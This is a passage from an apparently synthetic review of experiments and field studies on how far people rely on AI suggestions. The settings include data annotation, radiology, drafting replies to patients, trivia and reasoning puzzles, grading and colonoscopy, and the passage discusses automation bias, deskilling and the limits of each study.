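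Suggestions can also change the conclusions of a study that isn't testing a model. One label in the New York codebook, "Basing decisions on data", covers speakers who weighed research or evidence when deciding about the vaccine. Unaided annotators found it in 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of three personal motives, far behind not wanting to get the virus (21) and wanting life to return to normal (16). Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19 quotes, level with wanting life to return to normal. A health department deciding what to say about the next vaccine could draw quite different lessons from the two counts.

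### Catching errors in emissions figures

In the emissions task that Beck and colleagues designed, each of 2,784 crowd workers reviewed ten tables for which experts had already established the right figures. The researchers varied three features of the task independently, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups:

- Half of the annotators had to enter the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and the others only had to mark it.
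- The first three suggestions were all right for half of the annotators and all wrong for the rest.
- Half learned just before they started that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everybody received.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, on which four suggestions were wrong and three were right. The annotators' accuracy was about 67%. Accepting every suggestion would have given 43% (3 of 7), and rejecting every suggestion 57% (4 of 7). The annotators could therefore tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, but they did only about ten points better than if they had rejected them all.

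The annotators' success depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of garbled digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, both of which can be found by checking the table carefully. They caught only 31% of the rule violations.

Only 21% of the annotators also correctly handled one suggestion that was right, in a table from BlackBerry, because recognizing the figure as right took some knowledge of the two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. The others rejected it, which is hard to attribute to excessive trust in AI. Lack of knowledge probably explains many of the missed rule violations too. Beck and colleagues could not include a group that worked without suggestions, so it is unknown how many of these mistakes people would have made anyway.

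People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter a figure for each rejection, as the researchers had predicted. They were also more likely to accept incorrect suggestions, but their work was no less accurate overall. Annotators who had to supply corrections were right 68% of the time, against 66% for the others. In a regression that also took account of the annotators' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and speed, accuracy didn't differ. The paper's abstract says that the requirement "reduced human engagement and increased the tendency to accept incorrect suggestions", from which a reader would naturally infer that the work got worse.

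Accuracy held up because requiring annotators to enter a corrected figure raised undercorrection (accepting wrong suggestions) but lowered overcorrection (rejecting right ones), and the two roughly offset each other. Beck and colleagues interpret the drop in rejections as people avoiding work, which is probably part of the explanation. But an annotator who suspects a mistake and then can't find a better number in the table may also realize that the suggestion was right. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, it gives little reason to think that asking for corrections harms the data when good and bad suggestions are about equally common.

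**Early errors and the bonus.** Neither made a meaningful difference to any of the measures. People who had just seen three wrong figures in a row were no better at catching errors in the next seven tables than people who had seen three right ones. They may have judged each table afresh, or they may have arrived with opinions about AI that three examples couldn't shift. (The instructions didn't reveal which suggestions were wrong, so some annotators will have missed the early errors.)

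The bonus may have failed because people were already trying. Some wrote to the researchers that they enjoyed the task, and many spent longer on each screen than expected. The bonus may also have been too small, or too unlikely, to affect anybody's behavior. When people fail because they don't understand the accounting rules, a larger bonus probably wouldn't help unless it persuaded them to study the rules.

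**Attitudes to AI.** Beck and colleagues asked people six questions about their views of AI and automation, and a week later 1,230 of them reviewed the tables. Those with more favorable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after the researchers controlled for the other characteristics they had measured. Annotators who had not taken the survey performed about as well as those with favorable views, so typical annotators may also tend to accept too many wrong figures.

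Beck and colleagues present attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, and they recommend measuring them and recruiting a mix of people. But the sceptics also rejected more of the right suggestions, and somebody who rejects a lot will do well in a task where four suggestions out of seven are wrong. A hypothetical sceptic might catch 70% of errors and wrongly reject 30% of good suggestions, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 25%. On the experiment's seven tables, the sceptic would be right 70% of the time and the enthusiast 66%. If only 5% of the suggestions were wrong, the sceptic would still be right 70% of the time, but the enthusiast would be right 74% of the time. Real people would presumably reject less once they noticed that the model was usually right. Still, the sceptics' advantage in this experiment may not carry over to a model with few errors. The experiment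 also did not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people could explain the difference.

### Experts with and without suggestions

The four experts studied by Choi and colleagues were no harder to sway than crowd workers, although four is a very small sample. They began by listing topics for a set of interviews about AI policy in India. Two of them started with a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, mostly merged or deleted those topics, and ended up with 12. The other two started from nothing and ended up with 27, many of them closely tailored to the interviews.

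All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these had no counterpart in GPT-4's list, among them civil society advocacy and "Policing & Surveillance". Most of the five took up little space in the interviews, but the experts insisted on keeping policing. If all four had started from the model's list, they might never have thought of it. However, each expert read a different interview, so some of the difference may come from what the speakers talked about.

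The next stage was better controlled. The experts assigned the 20 agreed topics to the paragraphs of four new transcripts. Each expert worked on one transcript with GPT-4's suggestions and another without, so two experts covered each transcript and only one of them saw the suggestions. Agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, averaged 44% without suggestions and 72% with them. It was higher with suggestions on every transcript and for every expert. That consistency across experts is more persuasive than the very small p-value Choi and colleagues report, because they calculated it as if 176 paragraphs were independent, when the paragraphs came from only four people.

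Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?*, had the same annotators label social media comments about the housing market, first on their own and then by correcting a model's labels. The labels covered how worried the writer was and what the writer blamed or praised. With the model's help, annotators agreed with each other much more. They also used the labels in different proportions and combined them differently. The model's own labels showed no similar shifts, which makes it less likely that the comments themselves account for the change. But practice from the first round could have contributed to the higher agreement.

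Francis and colleagues describe this convergence as an erosion of human subjectivity. This is a loss if researchers are studying how differently people read the same angry comment about rent, but not if they only need a correct count of mentions of mortgage rates.

### The case for assistance

The most favorable results come from a task that mostly involves finding facts. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, worked with the staff of the Global Terrorism Database, who read several news reports about each attack and record details such as the country, the target, the weapon and the number of people killed. The staff have a background in the subject, and new annotators learn the codebook and practice on real documents under supervision. They recorded nine details for each of 212 sets of documents, partly with suggestions from GPT-4o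 mini (a small, cheap model) and partly without. The suggestions cut annotation time by 25%.

The staff adopted roughly 60% to two-thirds of the suggestions. They appear to have been selective, taking 92% of the suggested countries but only about 40% of the suggested locations, where the model might name a region when the codebook required a village. Gu and colleagues also found that staff who hadn't seen the suggestions gave the same answers as the model about 55% of the time, so seeing a suggestion seems to have changed perhaps one answer in ten. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different measures, but it is far smaller than the 40-point jump in Schroeder and colleagues' crowd votes. Trained people who look up facts in a news report have less reason to defer than crowd workers who must decide what counts as "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships".

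Gu and colleagues also found that unaided staff agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's suggestions are nearly as useful as a human colleague's. This is a fair argument for using the model as an assistant, but it doesn't show that the finished records were as accurate as before. The higher agreement they report between annotators who saw the suggestions doesn't show this either, because seeing the same suggestions inflates agreement.

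When the documents about an attack didn't contain a detail, the right entry was "not available", but most of the models that Gu and colleagues tested recognized only about a quarter of these cases and made up an answer in the rest. A made-up number of deaths looks just like a real one on the screen, and an annotator has to search all the reports to establish that none of them gives a number. Gu and colleagues don't report what share of these made-up answers the staff accepted, which is the figure one would most want before adopting the system.

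### When suggestions save time

Annotators are usually shown suggestions to save time, but experiments have had mixed results on whether this works. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, workers took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, 66 with highlighted labels and 78 or 79 with a list. Some of the difference is because the assisted workers had to answer an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were, but the results show no sign of the time saving the researchers had predicted.

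Choi and colleagues report that experts' speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute with suggestions, a gain of 133%. They left one of the four experts out of this calculation because of interruptions. That expert's recorded speeds were 208 words a minute with suggestions and 250 without. Because the sample is so small, including this one person would reduce the gain to about 64%.

The annotator's task probably explains part of the disagreement. The terrorism researchers had to write down facts scattered over several documents, so a correct suggestion spared them some searching and typing. Crowd workers who saw a list of tags still had to read the quote, consider the list and tick the boxes themselves, so accepting a suggestion saved them almost nothing, and they had more to read. Their high rate of agreement with GPT-4 therefore suggests that people can follow a model closely even when doing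 so isn't quicker. Saving effort can't be the only cause of reliance, though a list of tags may still spare people some of the thinking.

All of these savings come from short studies. Schroeder and colleagues' workers spent an average of 35 minutes on the task, and Beck and colleagues' ten tables took about nine minutes. Someone who reviews a model's labels every day for a year will learn where the model tends to err, but will also get bored. Beck and colleagues suspect that supplying corrections would feel more burdensome as a task went on, which could lead people to let more errors through. None of the experiments tested many experts. Choi and colleagues had four, and Gu and colleagues worked with the staff of a single database.

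The models are also old: the GPT-4 versions, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini date from 2023 and 2024. Gu and colleagues compared later models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their experts' answers and found none significantly better, but they didn't test whether people relied on those models more. Stronger models should make fewer errors on factual tasks. But if they mainly avoid garbled digits and figures from the wrong column, reviewers will still have to catch the kind of rule violations that Beck and colleagues' annotators mostly missed.

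## Experiments with clinicians and the general public

When a person and a model give the same right answer, researchers can't tell whether the person followed the model or reached the answer independently, so they make some suggestions wrong on purpose. Someone who gives the same wrong answer has probably followed the suggestion, especially if few people would arrive at that answer on their own. Beck and colleagues did this with emissions figures, and other researchers have done it with mammograms, messages to patients, film trivia and logic puzzles.

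This design measures susceptibility, meaning how often people go along with an error once it is on the screen. The harm in ordinary work also depends on how often the tool errs:

right answers lost = share of suggestions that are wrong × share of those that turn a right answer into a wrong one

Suppose a wrong suggestion leads a doctor to miss an answer they would otherwise have got right 40% of the time. A tool that is wrong in 30% of cases then causes 12 errors per 100 cases, while a tool that is wrong in 2% of cases causes fewer than one. Experimenters choose high error rates because they would otherwise need far more cases to collect enough errors. Planted errors may also differ in kind from real ones. A real tool probably fails most often on cases that are hard for people too, whereas an experimenter can attach a wrong answer to an easy case.

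### Does experience protect doctors?

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI, and 12 of the last 40 ratings were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

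The more experienced group did 26 points better when the suggestion was wrong, but the two groups were less than three points apart when it was right. A hospital that looked only at cases with right suggestions would therefore underestimate how much experience matters.

The falls of 60 and 37 points compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so they combine the harm of wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. If a beginner would get 65% right alone, right suggestions raised her accuracy by 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by 45. Sánchez classes evidence from simulated reading experiments as a "signal" that can suggest a hypothesis but not establish the size of an effect. The same review describes a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening program, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0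 with standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists can therefore find more cancers with a good tool even if they are very susceptible to planted errors.

Experience gave much better protection in a simulation by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) read 15 invented breast-imaging cases written by ChatGPT and checked by two radiologists. Each case came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a statement interpreting it. For each case, half the residents saw a correct estimate and the other half saw one that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points. All the residents then chose between a biopsy, more imaging, a short-term follow-up and routine yearly screening.

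| Residents | Right choice, right estimate | Right choice, wrong estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early-stage (years 1–3) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced (years 4–5) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The early-stage residents did especially badly when the AI gave a low risk estimate for a malignant case. They chose the right next step in 92% of malignant cases (23 of 25) when the estimate was right and 48% (12 of 25) when it was wrong.

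Both groups were less confident in the estimates when they were wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, the advanced residents' median confidence was 5 for right estimates and 1 for wrong ones, while the early-stage residents' median confidence was 4 for right estimates and 3 for wrong ones. Doubting an estimate may not help beginners much if they have no better answer of their own. Even when the estimate was right, the early-stage residents put only 44% of the malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group.

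Surprisingly, these advanced residents lost about one point to wrong suggestions, while the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study lost 37. The most likely reason is that the residents read a written description of the findings instead of looking at an image. Somebody had already done the hardest part of the interpretation, so a trained reader could see that the description didn't fit the percentage. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous shadow has less evidence to check the AI's suggestion against. The samples were also small, with ten residents in each group, and about half of the estimates were wrong, which may have taught the advanced residents to ignore them.

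In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers rated the same brain scans with and without AI markings, a comparison the other two studies lack. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

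These results suggest that experience helps doctors mainly by giving them something to check the suggestion against. It helps less when the evidence is ambiguous. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, stresses that even the most experienced mammogram readers did worse when given wrong suggestions. The statement also warns of underuse. Experts who resist wrong suggestions may also resist correct ones. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

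### Errors in drafted messages

A drafted message is harder for a doctor to check than a risk estimate. The estimate is a single number she can compare with her own impression, while a message may contain one wrong statement among several right ones. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites would catch errors in drafted messages. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, each doctor saw 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

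According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65 to 75%) failed to deal with the errors adequately, though all were fully qualified and the task was a routine part of their job. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. This figure depends heavily on how many errors the researchers planted. A doctor who catches 70% of errors has only a 24% chance of catching four in a row (0.7⁴), so about three-quarters of such doctors would send at least one reply with an error.

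Every doctor worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. But editing a draft requires a doctor to notice what shouldn't be there, rather than decide for herself what to include.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Unlike the experiments described so far, those in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) let people decline to answer. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They picked details that seldom appear in online text so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up answers, and it was wrong almost every time.

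In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In the second, which used prerecorded AI answers to rule out technical failures, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested the effect of payment. Half of the people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

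| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 4 the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it might above a list of search results. The effect was about the same as when people had to ask for the answer, so the effect doesn't depend on people seeking advice.

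Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, the average was 29.6 for people who worked alone and 75.9 for people with access to the AI, even though those with access were right about a third as often as those who worked alone.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain these results, because the tool was unreliable, but the participants couldn't know that. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others, so it isn't foolish to expect a chatbot to know the color of a football team's uniform. Collins's objection to the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, that acting sensibly on a false belief about the AI's accuracy isn't evidence of a bias, also applies here.

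Under the payment rule, a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents, so it paid to answer whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Paid participants with access to the AI put their confidence at 73.5 on average, so by their own estimate they were usually right to answer. In Study 3, they answered 16% of the questions correctly and 76% incorrectly, and would have lost about 36 cents over six questions. Paid participants without the AI would have lost about 3 cents. The main failure seems to have been misplaced confidence, which gave participants little reason to say "I don't know".

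Without payment, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across Studies 2 to 4. This fall is harder to defend, because people who consulted the AI only when they had no idea would have made more wrong guesses but kept the answers they knew. Some people must therefore have given up an answer that they knew or could have found.

For a labeling project, the lost "I don't know" answers may matter as much as the errors. When several annotators mark an item as unclear, they show that the instructions have a gap or that the item has no good answer. If an AI suggestion makes them all confident, the project loses that warning.

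### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious answer that is wrong. Anyone can check an answer by thinking it through, without having to remember a fact. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

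Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as often as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 of the 359 participants had no chatbot. The rest opened it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

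People who worked alone were 45.8% accurate. Accuracy rose to 71.0% when people had a chatbot that was set to be right, and fell to 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those who worked alone (77.0% against 65.3%), and their confidence didn't reliably fall when they received more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across three experiments with 1,372 people, they count every case where someone followed a wrong answer from the chatbot as surrender. This happened 73.2% of the time when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In another 19.7% of these cases, people overrode the chatbot and got the puzzle right, and in 7.1% they overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong.

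This count of surrender is probably too high. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first, and people who worked alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed wrong advice would have given the same answer anyway. A rough correction is possible for the first experiment. Suppose that the people who opened the chat would have got 46% right alone. After wrong advice, at most 20% got the puzzle right. Wrong advice then cost them at least 26 right answers in every 100, about a third of the 80 cases in which they followed it. (People who enjoy hard thinking opened the chat less often, so those who did open it may have been weaker at the puzzles, and the loss may have been smaller.)

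It also isn't clear how closely people checked the chatbot's answers. Someone who thinks of 10 cents, asks the chatbot and reads an argument for 10 cents has done some checking, even though it didn't reveal the mistake. The experiment recorded people's answers, but those alone can't show whether someone read the explanation carelessly or was convinced by it.

In the second experiment, half of the people had 30 seconds per puzzle and the other half had unlimited time. Without AI, accuracy was 32.6% with the time limit and 46.9% without it. But once they had opened the chat, people with the time limit were no more likely to follow wrong advice (72.3%, against 74.6% for people with unlimited time). Rastogi and colleagues had found that people disagreed with wrong predictions more often when they had more time, so extra time seems to help only if people know how to use it.

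As in the emissions task, reliance on AI varied with people's attitudes. Those who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and followed more of the chatbot's wrong advice. People who did better on a short test of reasoning ability were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

### Paying people to be right

Payment helped in both sets of experiments, but its effect was limited. In Studies 3 and 4 by Marcoccia and colleagues, it raised the share of right answers among people who had the AI by 5 and 7 percentage points, about a third of the accuracy they had lost by having it. When people could choose whether to ask the AI, payment also made them ask it less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3 in Study 3). Paid participants with the AI answered "I don't know" slightly more often than unpaid ones, but still far less often than people without the AI.

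In those two studies, payment did not improve the accuracy of people who worked without the AI. A 10-cent reward doesn't help people remember a film, so the accuracy gain among people who had the AI most likely came from relying on it less.

The third experiment by Shaw and Nave had a stronger treatment. People in the treatment group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. They overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so the treatment improved their ability to tell good advice from bad and didn't just make them suspicious.

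Accuracy with wrong advice rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. But accuracy on a puzzle without the chatbot rose even more, from 42.4% to 64.2%, because people who try harder solve more puzzles. Compared with working alone, wrong advice therefore cost the control group about 12 points and the motivated group about 19. Payment and feedback made people better at the task with or without the AI, and they didn't shrink the damage that wrong advice did. (Each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, so these differences are imprecise.)

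Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their results don't show which reduced reliance more. Feedback may well have mattered more, since it shows people that the chatbot is often wrong, which payment alone doesn't do. Feedback is also harder to provide in real work, because an employer who already knew the right answer to every item wouldn't need annotators.

Beck and colleagues paid a bonus only to the most accurate 10% of annotators, and it made no meaningful difference. Paying people for each right answer and penalizing them for each wrong one gives them a reason to check every suggestion, provided they have some way to do so.

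### How often the suggestions are wrong

The share of wrong suggestions varied widely: 4 of 18 drafts in the message study, 12 of the last 40 mammograms, about half in the residents' simulation and the puzzles, and almost all of the film questions. This makes overall accuracy hard to compare between studies. A chatbot that is nearly always wrong can only lower accuracy, but in the first puzzle experiment, people who used a chatbot that was wrong half the time averaged about 51%, against 45.8% for people who worked alone.

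The results of the first puzzle experiment imply that people would be better off without the chatbot if it were wrong more than about 64% of the time. If w is the share of wrong answers, accuracy with the chatbot is 71.0 − (71.0 − 31.5) × w, which falls to 45.8, the accuracy without it, when w is 0.64.

| Group | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even share of wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
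| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 64% |
| Third experiment, control | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 69% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 47% |

The better people are on their own, the fewer errors the chatbot can make before it lowers their accuracy. Someone who would get 90% right alone could do worse with even a fairly good model if she followed its mistakes as readily as these participants did. The break-even shares for these puzzles don't apply to mammograms, where a missed cancer also does far more harm than a false alarm.

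The calculation assumes that people treat each suggestion the same way however often the model errs, which is doubtful because people adapt to some extent. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) describes two experiments in which 89 people used the advice of seven artificial advisers less than would have been best. This is the opposite of what happened with the film questions, and it suggests that studies built around wrong advice give a one-sided picture of how people use advice in general.

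If a model improves to one error in a hundred items, the total harm should fall, but each remaining error may be more likely to go unnoticed, because people who have just seen dozens of right answers have less reason to look closely. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether "I don't know" would become as rare with an AI that is usually right. To find out, researchers would have to give different groups the same questions and the same wrong suggestions, and vary only the number of right suggestions in between.

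## Field records and surveys from ordinary work

In ordinary work, people can usually ignore a suggestion, nobody has planted errors in it, and a student or patient will receive the result. Researchers studying such work report much less reliance on AI than one would expect from the experiments, although they can seldom tell how much of that reliance was misplaced.

### Feedback drafts for teaching assistants

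In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment in a university machine learning course. Eleven teaching assistants graded four homework assignments. They had to score every answer, but comments were optional and had always been rare. After a teaching assistant scored an answer and clicked "Done Grading", a draft comment from OpenAI's o4-mini model appeared for about half of the answers, chosen at random. The teaching assistant could send, edit or ignore it.

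The assistants saw 1,410 drafts and commented on 458 of them. They reported using the draft in 54% of the comments, which comes to about 248 drafts, or 18% of those they saw.

The drafts improved the feedback students received. They raised the share of answers with a comment by 10.8 percentage points. Three course experts also compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which answers had come with a draft. They preferred the comment on the answer with a draft in 65 pairs, mostly because it was more specific, and the other comment in 4. But the assistants spent about 11 seconds more per answer at the feedback stage when they had a draft.

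The finished comments averaged 0.60 in similarity to the drafts, on a word-sequence measure where 1 means identical. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that the assistants adapted the drafts and didn't just copy them. But this average includes comments the assistants said they wrote without the draft. If those scored 0.25, the comments that did use the draft would average about 0.9, which is close to copying. The assistants reported using the draft in 60% of comments on the first assignment and only 34% on the last, yet the average similarity on the last was 0.62, about the same as on the first. They may have borrowed more than they reported, or comments on the same homework answer may be worded similarly even when written independently.

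In 3.90% of cases, or about 55 answers, the assistants said they would have given a lower grade after seeing the draft. Several said drafts had helped them find mistakes they had missed in long answers. This would be a benefit, but the researchers don't report an independent regrading, so in some cases the assistant may have deferred to a draft that was wrong. The 3.90% is also a share of all answers with drafts, including those where the draft gave no reason to change the grade, so the assistants may have deferred much more often when the draft and the grade conflicted.

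The instructors asked that the drafts appear only after grading because they worried about over-reliance. An assistant who saw the draft first might have missed the same mistakes as the model, and the experiment can't measure how often that would happen.

Assistants used the drafts less towards the end of the semester. One told the researchers that when they just had to get the grading done, they stopped reading the drafts. The quickest way to finish grading was to leave no comment, whereas an annotator in a hurry on the emissions task would click "correct", because that was the quickest way to finish there. The same wish to save effort can therefore make people ignore suggestions in one job and accept them in another.

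### Drafted replies to patients

Doctors have had a similar choice since 2023, when the medical-records software company Epic began piloting AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. A clinician reads the patient's message and the draft, then starts from either the draft or a blank reply. Many US health systems have since adopted the feature, according to the American Society of Nephrology's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*.

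When AI drafts replies to patients' messages, most clinicians still start from a blank reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts over ten months. The rate rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its instructions to the model. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two other deployments. Clinicians used 12% of the drafts in one, while in the other the rate rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a follow-up that also included nurses. In that second deployment, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

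An average of individual usage rates can be misleading when clinicians differ a lot. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, clinicians used an average of 20% of their drafts, but as a group they used only about 14% of all drafts (8.6 out of 59.4 per person). Those with the highest usage rates must have tended to have fewer messages to answer. Pharmacists in primary care used 44% of their drafts, while primary care nurses, who had far more messages, used 11%.

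Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found a much higher rate at a Dutch hospital, where 100 clinicians started 58% of their 919 replies from the AI draft. The rate ranged from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopedics, although every department's drafts came from the same set of instructions.

Estimates of how much of the draft clinicians kept depend on the measure. By one count of matching words, only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, had a match of 10% or more with the draft. But on a second measure, the other 302 replies that started from a draft had a median overlap of 58%, compared with 16% for replies that started blank. Many clinicians who seem to have discarded the draft probably kept a good part of it.

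The low rates in the US could be read as underuse. Hu and colleagues found that reviewers often rated the drafts as highly as clinicians' replies, and as more empathetic. Many clinicians also wanted to keep the tool. If most drafts are good but four out of five go unused, clinicians seem to be rejecting a lot of useful help.

But clinicians lose little by ignoring a good draft if it wouldn't have saved them time. The Dutch clinicians took a median of 157 seconds to write a reply from scratch and 153 seconds when they kept a substantial part of the draft. The drafts shortened the writing, but clinicians spent longer reading before they began. In New York, replies that started from a draft took 331 seconds, compared with 355 for those that didn't, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, and the time spent reviewing or ignoring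 other drafts often canceled out the gain. The system there drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

A draft can also be well written and still be wrong for the patient. In an example from Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, a patient with a stomach virus asked when to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until the virus had cleared, which could take up to three weeks. The doctor, who knew which test the sample was for, told the patient to wait four weeks and explained what would follow if the result was high. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations found that drafts often missed this kind of clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). In a simulated cancer clinic that Hu and colleagues describe, about 7% of drafts carried a risk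 of severe harm or death.

The logs therefore don't establish that clinicians underuse the drafts. Someone would have to judge the unused drafts and estimate how long each would have taken to correct. Most of the drafts in these studies came from GPT-4, and clinicians may use more drafts as models improve and gain better access to patients' records.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

An experiment that lasts half an hour can't show how months of AI use affect people's own skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect among doctors in Poland in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Sánchez describes a randomized trial with 685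 patients in which the software raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Budzyń and colleagues examined only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations (226 of 795) before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. Romańczyk suspects that overreliance explains part of the fall, Fortune (2025) reports. Doctors used to a marker on the screen may search less carefully without one.

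The comparison can't establish that AI caused the fall, because other things may have changed between the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, the doctors may have been busier, or the detection rate may already have been falling. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced. But they could adjust only for recorded characteristics, and differences between patients can greatly affect detection. The Hospitalist reports that the odds were 3.6 times as high for patients aged 60 or over as for younger ones.

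Detection fell at every center, though by very different amounts. A problem at a single clinic is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a change that affected all of them, such as a rise in workload, could explain it. A comparison with similar clinics that didn't introduce AI would help more, because if detection had fallen by six points there too, AI would be an unlikely cause.

Judging by the figures in The Hospitalist, the fall also seems not to have affected all adenomas equally. Patients with at least one adenoma had an average of 0.22 advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) before AI and 0.28 afterwards. Multiplying by the number of such patients gives about 50 advanced adenomas in 795 examinations before AI and 41 in 648 afterwards, or 6.3 per 100 examinations in both periods. The doctors may have become less thorough about small growths while still finding the dangerous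 ones, or the later patients may have had fewer small growths.

If AI does erode skills, reliance also becomes harder to measure. The experiments compare people who use AI with people who work alone. Once everyone in a profession has used AI for years, the assisted group could look better partly because people have become worse at working without it.

### What workers report about their own checking

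Office work leaves fewer records than a hospital's message system, so researchers often ask people how they use AI. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who had more confidence in their own abilities reported more. The workers also said their effort had shifted from gathering information and producing text to checking the AI's answers and fitting them into their work.

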